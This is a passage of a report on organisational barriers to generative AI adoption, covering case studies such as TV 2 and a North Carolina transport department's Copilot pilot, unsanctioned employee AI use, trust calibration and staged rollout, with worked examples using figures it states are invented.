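TV 2 has about 1,000 employees, split roughly equally between Bergen and Oslo. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* draws on interviews with 17 of them, conducted between January and March 2026. Five worked in product and technology, five in support functions such as finance and personnel, and seven in editorial work or production. The researchers also had access to TV 2's October 2025 survey of AI use, which 260 people answered.

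Access to AI was not the main problem. In the survey, 82% of respondents used AI at work and 38% used it daily, although people with no interest in AI may have been less likely to answer. Use differed widely between units:

| Unit | Respondents | Use AI | Use it daily | Users who find it highly valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product and technology | 98 | 91% | 47% | 71% |
| Editorial unit A | 36 | 92% | 56% | 64% |
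| Production | 48 | 69% | 29% | 45% |
| Marketing | 18 | 67% | 17% | 42% |
| Editorial unit B | 17 | 59% | 18% | 20% |

The researchers attribute the gap between the two editorial units to differences in their content and work culture. Unit B's figures are uncertain because the 20% represents only two out of ten people.

The interviewees described four barriers within teams: opposing beliefs about AI, no shared way of using it, little time to experiment, and worries about quality and professional identity. One interviewee was impressed by an AI search tool on a course but then barely used it for months. An editorial employee disliked having their name on a piece "written by a robot".

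In one software team, these problems made each other worse. The team had written its own AI guidelines but still disagreed about what was acceptable. After a fault that people linked to AI-generated code, a sceptical developer began checking an enthusiastic colleague's work more closely, and others became reluctant to review code they suspected AI had written. The enthusiast eventually stopped promoting AI. The team had identified several trial projects worth pursuing but carried out none of them. TV 2 had picked this team as an informative example of barriers, so the case illustrates how adoption can stall but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

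### Why good practice did not spread

TV 2 had general guidelines on AI, but its units read them differently, partly because they feared different mistakes. Editorial staff were protecting the company's credibility, technology teams wanted to develop software faster, and operational units needed stable systems. Teams could also choose their own tools, and one interviewee described the culture as "anything goes".

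As a result, each team learned about a different tool while following its own interpretation of the rules. A team that found a good method had no regular channel for sharing it, and a team with other software might not have been able to copy it. The teams' experience with AI therefore became more uneven, which presumably made it harder to agree on common rules later.

A head of content development, whose job included building a common understanding of AI, described a pitch for a popular programme that included a picture of a house at the edge of a forest. Colleagues could not find the place, because AI had generated it. The interviewee said that images like this can leave people feeling deceived. Someone preparing a pitch may reasonably use a picture to suggest a mood, while someone planning the filming may just as reasonably take it for a real location. A rule that pitches must label generated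 images would prevent this confusion, while general advice to use AI responsibly would not. The rule has to come from somebody with authority over both groups.

Interviewees asked for AI champions outside the technology department and for more opportunities to share experience. One wanted fewer success stories and said, "We need worst-case examples." The software team's fault could have served as such an example, but other teams had not heard about it.

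This happened during a reorganisation. The technology department had moved to five product domains with about 15 teams, which had gained more freedom to make decisions. Research at TV 2 from before generative AI was widely used there had found unclear roles and tension between units over priorities. Interviewees said AI was competing with the reorganisation for attention and resources.

The researchers conclude that AI did not create new organisational problems but may have intensified old ones. The first claim is well supported, since the earlier research found much the same tensions. Supporting the second would require a comparison with a similar company that was not reorganising, or with TV 2 before AI. A single case also can't show how common these barriers are, or whether removing them would have made the company more productive. TV 2's survey recorded staff opinions of AI's value but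 did not measure what they produced with it.

### What enterprise architects could coordinate

Many large firms already employ enterprise architects, who map systems and processes across departments and advise on changes to them. In the dissertation *Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability for Scalable and Sustainable Generative AI*, Ettinger (2025) examined whether they could coordinate adoption. Ettinger held 16 interviews in November and December 2024 with 20 people, mostly architects. Their companies included makers of consumer goods, financial firms and a logistics group.

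Several participants said that their data were not ready. One at a property company thought a firm should get its data strategy right before shining "big torches" on its data with generative AI. An architect at a Swedish security group described most of the group's information as "like a black box", because its units kept data in their own ways. Another architect had met few others who paid much attention to data. If that is typical, architects' maps of their firms often leave out the data that an AI assistant most needs.

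Participants also had to deal with hype. An architect at an American financial firm complained that uninformed people chased each new product. At a consumer goods company, the chief executive wanted more AI in every area, but the company had no coherent plan for introducing it. A participant at a British financial firm described "a massive sort of sprawl", with many people working independently. Hype did, however, bring some of the architects' teams more money.

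Few of the enterprise architects could coordinate much. Most reviewed or advised on proposals that other departments had already made, and some heard about projects late. One struggled to win acceptance from senior managers, and another said that colleagues sometimes saw architects as "the bad guys". The head of generative AI at a technology company admitted still being confused about what enterprise architecture was. Architects can use a map to see which departments a project will affect, but it gives them no authority over those departments' budgets or staff.

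Ettinger concludes that architects could do much more to help firms adopt AI. This conclusion calls for caution because Ettinger worked for SAP LeanIX, which sells software for enterprise architects, and recruited participants mainly from its customers. Most firms also had only one participant, and Ettinger did not compare results at firms with strong and weak architecture teams. Architects' admissions that their influence is limited are more convincing, because they have little reason to play down their own work.

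### Who has to agree

Before a tool can use a company's records, several people usually have to agree. For the construction firm's cost assistant, they might be the following:

| Who | What they have to agree to | Why they might hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating, as the business unit | Paying for the assistant and using it | It may not save enough time |
| IT | Connecting and maintaining it | Three suppliers' systems need links that keep working |
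| Security | Letting records reach the model | Tender prices could leak |
| Legal adviser | The supplier's terms | Clients' contracts may require confidentiality |
| Accounts staff and site managers, as data owners | Preparing records and setting access | They do extra work for another department |
| Staff representatives | The effect on employees | Managers might use it to judge site managers |

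In a firm of a hundred people, one director may have several of these roles, but in a large company each may belong to a separate department with a queue of other requests. Staff representatives also have a formal say in some countries. German works councils, for example, have a legal right to take part in decisions about systems that can monitor employees. Their concern about such systems has some basis, since people in the German survey by Arntz and colleagues were more likely to have AI assign their tasks or evaluate their performance if their employer had introduced their main AI tool, although both were rare.

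Separate vetoes can block many proposals even if each reviewer is lenient. For example, if six reviewers each approve 90% of proposals at the first attempt, only 53% get past all six when their objections are unrelated, compared with 90% when they all object to the same weak proposals. Real firms presumably fall somewhere in between.

Delays build up when departments review a proposal one after another. If six reviewers take two weeks each, approval takes twelve weeks although nobody has been slow. One objection can also restart the process. If the legal adviser insists on storing the data in Britain and the supplier can't do that, the firm needs another supplier, and IT and security have to begin their reviews again.

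Reviewers also have reasons to be more cautious than the firm should be. Suppose the assistant would save £50,000 a year and carries a 5% annual risk of a leak costing £200,000. The expected loss is £10,000 a year, so the firm should go ahead. But the head of security would get the blame for a leak and no credit for faster bids, so it makes sense for them to ask for another month of checks. Separate budgets add to the problem, as when estimating and accounts each turned down their half of a project that would have paid overall.

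These figures are invented, and neither study of coordination measured how long approval takes. Some delay is also useful. Duke Health's four-month security review found a weakness in how an early version of its assistant checked access to patients' records. Firms can save time without removing such checks by letting reviewers work in parallel, or by deciding in advance which uses need a full review. A healthcare company in Ettinger's study had rules for which uses went to management and which a project team could approve itself.

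### Unsanctioned use

An estimator who faces a twelve-week wait can open a free chatbot the same evening. The best recent estimate of how often employees break the rules this way comes from a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, which the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG ran between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that 58% of employees in the survey used AI for work, 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use.

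The 44% counts those who broke a policy, which is not quite the same as using unapproved tools. Employees may break a policy by pasting customers' details into an approved tool, and those in a firm without a policy can use a free chatbot without breaking any rule. If the 44% counts only employees who use AI, it amounts to about a quarter of all employees.

Newer commercial surveys disagree widely, partly because they count different things:

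- Between a fifth and a third of workers at large organisations used AI outside the IT department's control, according to a survey by the computer maker Lenovo that Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* describes.
- Two-thirds of office workers secretly used banned AI tools, as Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reports.
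- In an online poll of 1,020 employees in May 2026, 76% used AI tools they had found themselves, according to HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. Their employers may have had no objection.

Approved and unapproved use can also be hard to tell apart, because both may involve the same chatbot. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben*, found that the share of German workplaces using generative AI rose from 5% in 2023 to 24% in 2025, and that most of these workplaces relied on freely available tools.

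The clearest risk is that confidential information leaves the firm. *Detecting Shadow AI* recounts that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded source code to a public chatbot. It also cites a 2025 IBM study in which one in five organisations had suffered a breach due to unapproved AI, and breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations with a lot of unapproved AI. The study covers organisations that have had a data breach, so the one-in-five figure does not apply to ordinary firms. Firms with a lot of unapproved AI may also have weaker security in general, which could explain part of the extra cost.

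The firm also risks losing track of how its staff reached a decision. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) points out that personal accounts, and AI features inside approved software, make AI use harder to see and audit. If the estimator's chatbot suggested a price for groundworks, nobody reviewing the bid later could find out what the estimator had entered or what the chatbot had returned.

Employees often use unapproved AI tools because their employers don't provide adequate ones. In a survey described in the Journal of Accountancy, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. In the May 2026 poll, 52% had either no tools from their employer or only free public ones, and just 21% had clear guidelines for their own role. Banning unapproved tools would not improve the approved ones, and might only lead more people to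 hide their use.

Employees' use of personal AI tools can also show a firm where AI is useful. Fortune (2025) reports that Project NANDA's study, the source of the 95% failure claim, found employees using personal AI tools at more than 90% of companies, while 40% of companies had bought subscriptions. The first figure counts a company even if only a few of its staff use AI, and the sample was small and not random. NANDA's claim that personal tools often bring better returns than official projects is also weakly supported. But staff who choose a tool for their own work and keep using it have at least found a task for it, which many firms say they can't do.

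In a survey reported in the Journal of Accountancy, 57% of people who shared possibly sensitive information with unapproved AI tools said their direct manager knew they used them. A firm could ask staff which tasks they use AI for, then provide a safe tool for the most common ones. It would have to promise not to punish honest answers, because otherwise the staff who had learned the most would have the most reason not to answer.

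### Central control, local freedom and mixed arrangements

Johnson & Johnson, a health care company, controls its use of generative AI centrally. *Gen AI Present and Future* includes Chandna's interview with its chief information officer, Jim Swanson. A central group reviewed nearly 900 uses of generative AI for ethical, regulatory and compliance risks, and security and architecture experts help review every new proposal. Employees must take a course before using generative AI, and 47,000 of more than 130,000 had taken it. The company directs them to an internal tool instead of public ones.

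Swanson said the review had helped the company concentrate on the most valuable uses. In April 2026 the company was still focusing on core processes such as drug development, according to Tuoi Tre News' *J&J sees AI halving the time to generate drug development leads*, and Swanson said AI had halved the time needed to refine promising compounds. That reduction is a result of using AI and does not show that central review works better than the alternatives. Swanson also runs the system he is judging, and he gave no figures for how long reviews take or how many proposals fail.

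Ettinger found that companies with centralised architecture teams tended to put compliance and reporting first, sometimes at the expense of new ideas. The dissertation describes central intake of proposals in one passage as helping architects to see what is going on, and in another as making this harder. The effect probably depends on whether the architects belong to the central group or a separate AI team runs the intake.

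Local freedom got many people at TV 2 using AI quickly, but left their methods scattered. The German survey suggests a similar trade-off. Arntz and colleagues found that 45% of users whose employer had introduced their main tool used AI often or always, compared with 23% of other users. The first group also reported larger gains in speed and quality, and said AI relieved them of more work, even compared with AI users at the same workplace. Training is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two groups did not clearly differ in training within the same workplace. However, employers may introduce tools mainly where the work suits AI best, so the survey does not show that introducing them caused the gains.

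Local freedom does not help much with changes that need other people's consent, such as shortening meetings. In the Copilot trial, meetings took as long as before.

Mixed arrangements try to keep the advantages of both central and departmental control. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) addresses problems its researchers observed in practice, including unclear accountability and uneven use of tools. It proposes that the centre set minimum requirements and provide templates, while business units monitor their own AI systems and report which shared tools don't work for them. *Beyond the Data Mesh Illusion* (2026) applies a similar idea to company data. A central hub makes data easy to find and trust, and departments take on more ownership of their data as they gain experience. The paper acknowledges that changing roles, incentives and training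 would be expensive, but does not estimate the cost.

Both are designs, and neither includes a comparison with firms run in other ways. A company with many similar branches could provide one by letting some branches approve low-risk uses within central rules while others sent every proposal to a central board. It could then compare approval times, the number of uses that lasted and the number of incidents.

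So far, the case for splitting decisions between a firm's director and its departments rests mostly on reasoning about who would be harmed by a mistake. If an estimator at a construction firm uses a chatbot to tidy up a letter and it comes out badly, the estimator can rewrite it, so there is little reason to involve anyone else. If the estimating department lets an AI assistant search the accounts, the assistant could expose the salaries of the whole staff. The director should therefore decide which tools may see which records, but let the estimators work out which questions are worth asking.

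## Studies of users' trust in AI output

Once the director has approved the cost assistant, each estimator still has to decide whether to rely on it. That decision depends partly on whether they trust its output, such as the reason it gives for an overrun. Estimators may trust the output but not how the supplier and the employer handle data, since an accurate assistant could still leak tender prices or let a manager read the questions that staff ask it. They may also distrust management's intentions, suspecting that the firm will need fewer estimators once the assistant works.

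These three kinds of trust need different remedies. A contract can settle where the data go, but it does not affect whether the answers are right. A better model should increase trust in the output, but it may well worry people more about their jobs. A survey that offers "lack of trust" as a single option combines all three, which is another reason to be careful with the low rank that technology executives give that option.

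### When checking costs more than it saves

Calibrated trust is hard to achieve because measures against trusting a tool too little can lead people to trust it too much, and vice versa. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, cite research in which greater transparency made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether or not it was correct. When people had to think for themselves first, they over-relied on the tool less but also liked it less.

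How much trust a task warrants depends on how long the output takes to check. Suppose an estimator takes 30 minutes to do a task by hand. With an AI assistant, writing the request takes 5 minutes and checking the answer takes 10, but one answer in five is so wrong that the estimator has to redo the task by hand. The expected time is 5 + 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 21 minutes, which saves 9 minutes. With these figures, the assistant saves time only if checking takes less than 19 minutes.

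Three tasks in the construction firm might compare as follows, if each takes 30 minutes by hand and the assistant is equally accurate on all of them:

| Task | Time to check | Expected time with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A letter to a client | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |
| The reason a past job overran, with links to the records | 10 minutes | 21 minutes |
| A groundworks price for a new tender | 20 minutes | 31 minutes |

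An estimator who uses the assistant for letters but not for prices is therefore being consistent. Two estimators can also reasonably disagree about whether to use it for the same task, because an experienced one may find in 10 minutes what takes a trainee 20. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) raises the related problem that work can look complete even when the person who requested it does not understand it well enough to verify it.

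The estimator could also skip the check. The task then takes 5 minutes, but one answer in five goes out wrong. A checked answer takes 21 minutes, so skipping the check saves time on average only if an uncaught mistake causes less than 80 minutes of extra work (5 + 0.2 × 80 = 21). A clumsy letter causes less than that, but a tender that is £50,000 too high could lose the firm the job.

Much of the checking is necessary only because a language model may guess when it lacks the information to answer, and a guess looks like any other answer. If the assistant gave no answer in exactly the one case in five where it would have been wrong, the estimator could skip the check and do only the unanswered tasks by hand. The expected time would fall from 21 minutes to 11, although the assistant would get no more answers right. Firms comparing products should therefore test how often each one guesses as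 well as how often it is right.

### Eight weeks with Copilot at a transport department

Few studies follow the same people before and after they start using a tool. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) does so for an eight-week pilot of Microsoft 365 Copilot at the North Carolina Department of Transportation in 2025. The department is a public body with about 11,000 employees. It has no competitors, but it employs engineers, planners and office staff much as a large construction firm does. One of the three researchers works there.

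The 175 participants took a course of one to two hours before they got access to Copilot, and training continued throughout the pilot. The department told them to keep confidential information out of Copilot, to review its output, and not to base engineering or legal decisions on it without validation. Participants rated their agreement with 16 statements before the training and again in the last week. Of the 133 who answered both times, the researchers left out nine who had given the same rating to every statement in one of the surveys, leaving 124.

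| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot is useful | 3.85 | 3.62 |
| Copilot is easy to use | 3.60 | 3.69 |
| I intend to use it | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| I trust it | 3.20 | 3.24 |

Only the fall in the usefulness ratings is too large to put down to chance. Before the pilot, 81% of the participants had used Copilot rarely or never, so their first ratings were mostly expectations. Shoghli and colleagues conclude that the participants corrected those expectations as they used Copilot. The participants apparently found it less useful than they had hoped but still worth using, since their intention to use it did not fall.

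The stable trust rating hides larger changes. It averages statements about reliable output with one about sensitive data, so it mixes two kinds of trust. A separate question about concerns keeps them apart. Combining the two groups for which Shoghli and colleagues report the answers gives these approximate shares:

| Concern about Copilot | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 44% |
| Privacy or data | 56% | 23% |
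| Jobs or skills | 18% | 44% |
| None | 18% | 39% |

Concern about the output and the data fell, while concern about jobs and skills more than doubled. The jobs and skills category partly reflects distrust in management, but it also includes people's fears of losing their own skills or relying too much on the tool. A department that tracked only the average trust rating would have seen no change.

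Staff may have worried less about accuracy partly because they avoided using Copilot for tasks where accuracy was hard to check. Before the pilot, 73% expected to use it for data and charts, but only 43% reported doing so. For presentations, the share fell from 62% to 34%, while for summarising it rose slightly, from 89% to 92%. Someone who attended a meeting can check a summary of it quickly, whereas checking a chart means going back to the numbers. Copilot may also have been worse at data, charts and presentations, as one participant said of its functions in Excel.

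Shoghli and colleagues also sorted the participants by their first ratings into 35 sceptics, 70 cautiously positive people and 19 champions, and then applied the same boundaries to the second ratings. Fourteen sceptics became cautiously positive, and 13 champions moved to a lower group. Of the cautiously positive, nine became champions and eight became sceptics. In all, 44 people (35%) changed groups, although the sizes of the groups changed little.

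Some of this movement would probably have happened without Copilot. People who give unusually high or low ratings once tend to give more ordinary ones the next time, and champions were already in the highest group, so they could only stay there or move down. The pilot had no comparison group of staff without the tool, so it can't show how much of the movement came from experience.

It also does not show whether anyone's trust became better calibrated, because nobody measured how often Copilot was right. A champion who became less enthusiastic may have become more realistic, or may have given up on using Copilot for charts after one bad result.

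### How workers find out what a tool is good for

Interviews give a better idea of how such opinions form. For *Beyond Training*, Sahni and Chilton (2025) interviewed ten regular Copilot users between September and December 2024. Six worked in energy and chemicals, and the rest in consulting, transport and media.

Their opinions differed by task, much as the transport department's did. All 14 of their comments about help with writing were favourable, compared with 31 of 44 about notes and summaries and one of six about presentations. One set of meeting notes was missing a whole section of an important discussion. Only someone who was at the meeting would notice an omission like this, because nothing in the notes looks wrong.

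An analytics manager at a transport company said her team had stopped using Copilot for all technical discussions after one bad experience, "because we don't want to get it wrong". One error is weak evidence of how often a tool fails, since a tool that is wrong one time in a hundred can be wrong on the first day. But the team may still have been right to stop, because even a fairly reliable tool may not be worth using if mistakes in technical notes are expensive and take a long time to find.

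Participants mostly learned about Copilot from colleagues or by trying things out. Nine of the ten thought formal training would be useful, yet seven had ignored the introductory videos. One learned a useful prompt when a colleague typed it into the meeting chat by mistake. A couple of participants tried a new use for about 15 minutes before giving up. Seven rated Copilot's effect on their efficiency at 6 or more out of 10, but only two rated their confidence in using all its features at 7 or more.

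Low use can also come from a misunderstanding unrelated to trust. One participant's colleagues mistook a counter of replies within a conversation for a limit on their total use, so they hardly used the tool.

In *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, Übellacker (2025) proposes that people who run into an AI tool's limits come to trust it more, because they stop expecting too much and see it succeed at smaller things. In this account, they then try the tool on new tasks and discover further limits. They also tell their colleagues, who find them more convincing than the technical staff. Übellacker also suggests that an organisation becomes readier for AI when it turns these lessons into rules and regular ways of sharing experience. The account is based on interviews with seven people in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands who had introduced AI in organisations.

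The evidence for this account is thin. Four of the seven participants came from an online community of language-model enthusiasts and the other three were Übellacker's own contacts, and the participants were largely describing other people's trust. The transport department's results support only half of the account. Among people who changed groups, trust rose for the sceptics, from 2.91 to 3.52, but fell for the champions, and the overall average barely changed. Experience may well make trust more realistic without increasing it.

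### Does low trust keep firms from using AI?

Most of the 100 British businesses that DSIT interviewed between March and May 2025 had concerns about trusting AI, but said these had not prevented or delayed its deployment. The firm with the unreliable truck cameras was an exception, and there were a few others. Press reports of hacking had put some businesses off. One had become less keen because a client was worried about security, and another had postponed buying a tool that was not yet reliable enough to justify its price. When asked about the challenges of using AI safely, some businesses also said worries about client data had stopped them.

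This finding may understate the role of trust. A firm that has found no use for AI has no deployment that distrust could delay, so it can truthfully say that trust has not held it back. DSIT also sought out the people in charge of technology, who may worry less than the staff who would have to rely on the output.

Many firms dealt with their doubts about AI by checking its output. In the survey, 67% of businesses using AI reported significant human input or checking, and only 2% reported none. A mid-sized retailer had "a lot of trust in AI" as long as people oversaw it and the firm vetted it first, so its trust depended on its own checks. Some businesses put more trust in well-known brands. A supplier's reputation can help a firm judge how its data will be handled, but is much less useful for judging whether the model can price groundworks.

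Businesses that did not use AI were more likely to distrust it, often because they did not understand it well. Distrust may keep firms from using AI, or firms may distrust AI because they have never used it. Some firms may also have work that AI does badly, which would give them good reason to distrust and avoid it.

The transport department's pilot gives some support to the idea that distrust comes from inexperience, since concern about accuracy fell by 30 percentage points in eight weeks. However, inexperience does not fully explain the distrust of most sceptics, because 21 of the 35 were still sceptical at the end, after training and weeks of access. Their average rating of Copilot's usefulness fell from 2.92 to 2.64.

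Too little trust is also likely to last longer than too much. An estimator who relies heavily on the assistant and checks its answers will find its errors, but one who has stopped using it gets no new evidence and may go on avoiding it long after a better model has replaced the one that failed. The team that gave up on Copilot for technical discussions in 2024 would have this problem unless somebody tried it again. A firm can guard against this with little effort by testing each new version on a few past tasks with known answers.

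To test whether distrust stops people from using AI, researchers could offer a random half of a firm's non-users a supervised trial of the tool on their own work, and record how accurate the output was and how much people trusted it. If trust rose to match the tool's accuracy but people still did not use it, something other than distrust was stopping them.

### Unchecked work that reaches colleagues

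In the checking example, the person who asks the question also deals with the consequences of a wrong answer, but at work this often falls to somebody else. If the estimator spends 5 minutes on a request and forwards the answer unread, the estimator seems to have saved 25 minutes. A colleague who does not know the job might then need 20 minutes to check the answer and, one time in five, another 30 minutes to redo the work. The colleague would spend 26 minutes on average, bringing the total to 31 minutes for a task that takes 30 by hand.

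Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University use the term "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but does little to advance the task. They surveyed 1,150 American desk workers in August and September 2025. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), 40% had received workslop in the past month, and they spent an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance. About half of respondents thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability.

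BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* puts the cost of workslop at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures match only if the $186 applies just to employees who received workslop, because the same loss across all 10,000 employees would total about $22 million a year.

Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, makes three objections to the cost estimate:

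- The survey did not ask how much time people spend on poor work that colleagues produce without AI. Someone who sends a careless AI report might otherwise have sent a careless report of their own.
- It asked about bad AI-generated work but not about good AI-generated work, so it can't show whether AI costs a firm more time than it saves.
- Some of the answers look careless. About 10% of respondents said that receiving workslop made a colleague seem more capable, trustworthy and intelligent.

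One of the researchers partly answered the first objection, telling AB magazine that an instance of workslop takes about 20 minutes longer to deal with than if the sender had not used AI. Counting only those 20 of the 116 minutes reduces the $9 million to about $1.6 million, or $13 per employee per month. This lower figure is still only a guess, because recipients can't know what the sender would have written without AI. It would also be too low if AI leads people to send reports they would not otherwise have written, since all 116 minutes would then be extra time.

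Managers received workslop more often than other staff (54% against 38.5%), according to BetterUp, perhaps because more people send them work. Among respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 18% admitted that they had sent out poor or careless material written with it. Some senders presumably did not admit it, or did not realise how poor their work was. But BetterUp sells coaching as a remedy, so it has a reason to overstate the problem.

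Workslop can weaken trust between colleagues even when it wastes little time. According to *The Fabricated Front* (2026), an analysis of 1,250 interviews with professionals, people judge a colleague's competence and effort partly from how they write, and AI can hide those signs. Disclosing AI use does not necessarily help, because colleagues may trust the sender less for it. *The Fabricated Front* therefore warns that people may formally comply with disclosure rules while still hiding what matters.

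Fortune (2026) reports that in a survey of 2,037 working Americans for the software company WalkMe, the share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. Workers may have become more open about using AI, or only less willing to admit hiding it.

Using AI may also make people less likely to ask each other for help. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), participants read descriptions of work done with and without AI, then said how likely they would be to turn to colleagues. AI use lowered those intentions, but using the AI in a shared space visible to colleagues protected against the drop. The study measured intentions in imagined situations, and real behaviour may differ. In the construction firm, an estimator who asks the assistant about an overrun instead of phoning the site manager will not hear about anything the site manager never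 wrote down.

Choudhuri and colleagues asked 1,534 Microsoft employees which qualities they valued in people and AI systems at work, and what they expected of colleagues who send them AI-supported work. One respondent said that "the bottleneck has shifted from generating to verifying". Microsoft is a software company where AI use is routine, so its staff may have met this problem earlier than most. The researchers argue that companies should design tools as much for the people who receive AI-supported work as for those who produce it.

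A rule that the sender checks the work would probably help the construction firm more than a label saying that AI wrote it. The estimator who asked the question can check the answer in 10 minutes, while a colleague who doesn't know the job needs 20. The whole task takes 21 minutes if the estimator checks the answer and 31 if the colleague does.

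## Reports on adding AI to existing work in stages

A rule about who checks the assistant's answers is a change to the firm's procedure, and firms usually get that far only after several earlier stages. They choose a use, try it with a few staff, connect it to their existing software, change the procedure around it and then extend it. For the cost assistant, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the construction firm does | What should be true before it goes on |
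|---|---|---|
| Choose a use | Picks the question of why past school projects ran over budget | Estimators ask it often, the records exist and somebody can check the answers |
| Trial | Lets three estimators test the assistant on copied records of 20 finished jobs | It saves time even after checking, and the estimators keep using it |
| Connect | Links it to the tenders, invoices and site records | People can see only what they are allowed to see, and new records reach it promptly |
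| Change the procedure | Has site managers record why costs moved, and estimators check the answers they ask for | Bids take less time overall and contain no more mistakes |
| Extend | Adds other building types | Their records are as good as those for schools |

The result of a trial depends on how the firm did the work before, as well as on the AI tool. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an online retailer that tested AI versions of several processes against its usual ones in randomised experiments, keeping prices and everything else the same. In one case, the retailer compared a chatbot with a process that offered customers no live help before a sale.

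A successful trial is also weak evidence that the later stages will work. A trial with three keen estimators and copied records doesn't test whether the access rules will work or whether the site managers will write anything down.

### How an energy company looked for its first uses

Many firms never settle on a use for AI. In *Adopt-an-AI-Researcher*, Sami, Rasheed and colleagues (2026) describe a mid-sized European energy company that hosted two AI researchers for six weeks in March and April 2025 to help it find one. The researchers held 16 group interviews with 15 employees from nine functions, including customer service, finance and IT. They first asked which tasks took the most time and where staff had to copy information between systems, then asked where AI might help.

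The interviews, together with internal documents and observation, produced 41 possible uses, which the researchers sorted into six categories. They ranked the categories by judgement, without a scoring system, according to the needs that staff had raised, ease of implementation and expected value:

1. Reporting, such as drafting financial reports
2. Searching documents and handling emails
3. Predicting equipment failures
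4. Detecting anomalies, such as fraud
5. Budgeting and forecasting
6. Other uses, such as allocating staff

Forecasting was among the needs employees raised most often, but it ranked only fifth because it required combined historical data, which the company did not have in a usable form. The company ran more than 100 information systems, and staff described disconnected records and error checks they had no time to do. Reporting and document search ranked first because the documents already existed and an employee would review the output. Predicting failures needed much the same data as forecasting, but ranked higher because faults in the distribution network are so expensive.

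Sami and colleagues conclude that the state of the data, rather than demand, determined where the company could start. This result comes partly from their method, because they judged ease of implementation mainly by whether the information already existed. Ranking by value alone might have put forecasting higher and led the company to repair its historical data first.

The project produced two demonstrations, one that drafts replies to customers' emails for a person to approve and one that searches internal documents. Nothing had gone into regular use by the end of the study. Nobody measured the demonstrations' effect on daily work, and the study did not follow what the company did next. The interviews took little staff time, roughly 50 to 120 hours in total, as they lasted about 24 hours with two to five employees in each.

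### How far 12 companies have got with agents

*Agentic AI in Industry* shows where companies get stuck later on. Its researchers interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. They placed each company at the highest level that participants reported in regular production:

| Level | What the company uses | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tools that staff have found for themselves | 0 |
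| 1 | Assistants that the company provides | 7 |
| 2 | Agents that handle limited tasks, such as reviewing code | 4 |
| 3 | Several agents that share out work under human direction | 1 |
| 4 | Agents that write complete software from a general request | 0 |
| 5 | Agents that monitor and repair software by themselves | 0 |

Four of the companies had experimented with more advanced systems than they used in production. One of them, which had to meet safety regulations, had built a group of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions. Safety work required documented limits on the tool's behaviour, and the company could not provide these because the agents' output varied.

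Four barriers kept companies from moving up:

- Agents lacked information that was scattered across code, requirements and regulations, or that was too long for them to use at once.
- They did badly with material specific to the company, such as its own programming languages.
- Their output varied, and automatic tests could not establish whether it did what people had intended.
- Confidentiality rules kept some data on the company's premises, where it often had to run smaller and less capable models.

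People therefore had to check the output, which became harder as the agents produced more. One company required two people to review code. The company at level 3 had a single cloud platform and few old systems, but it still needed people to judge whether the output made sense.

Because the interviews cover only software development, the levels can't be applied directly to builders or shops. The problems of scattered information and confidentiality probably apply almost unchanged, since the construction firm has records in three systems and tender prices to protect. Checking AI output should be an even bigger problem there, because programmers can run tests that catch some of the mistakes. The need to document a tool's limits in advance would apply to structural calculations, but hardly to letters. Unusual programming languages matter little outside software, though a firm's own abbreviations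 can cause similar but milder problems.

### What British firms planned to buy

In early 2025 DSIT asked 919 British firms that used AI or planned to how they would invest in it over the next 12 months. Ready-made applications were the most common answer, at 65%, followed by embedding AI in current applications and processes, at 59%. Only 22% planned to build bespoke systems. (Firms could give more than one answer.)

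These plans and the interviews suggest that most firms prefer small steps. A small retailer said it would usually begin with a "quick, easy, cheap test". A large business in the farming, mining, manufacturing and energy group had not built its own tool "because we don't know [precisely] what we want from it". Among firms planning to adopt AI within a year, 47% had not set a specific budget.

The figures are better evidence that firms prefer cheap tools than that they prefer to keep old procedures, since a builder could reorganise all its bidding around a ready-made product or pay for a bespoke system that leaves its procedures unchanged. "Embedding" could mean anything from switching on a feature in an email program to rebuilding a department's work. Most American businesses that used AI had not changed their operations to accommodate it, so "embedding" probably refers more often to smaller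 changes.

### Small steps or a redesign?

Adding AI in small steps lets staff keep their routines and learn what a tool gets wrong before anything important depends on it. It also limits the losses when a project fails, and failures are common even among firms that eventually succeed. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) studied 51 successful deployments at 41 organisations through interviews held between August 2025 and February 2026. In 61% of cases, at least one AI project had failed before the successful one, and 73% of the deployments had deliberately started small.

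Critics reply that a firm that adds AI to an old process keeps most of the old costs. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. A person has to check the work each time AI hands it back, but if AI carries out several steps in a row, the person checks only the final result.

Suppose a costing job in the construction firm has five steps that take 10 minutes each by hand, and AI can do three of them. Asking AI for a piece of work and checking it together take 7 minutes, and AI gets each step right 90% of the time. If the estimator finds a mistake, they redo by hand all the steps in that piece of work.

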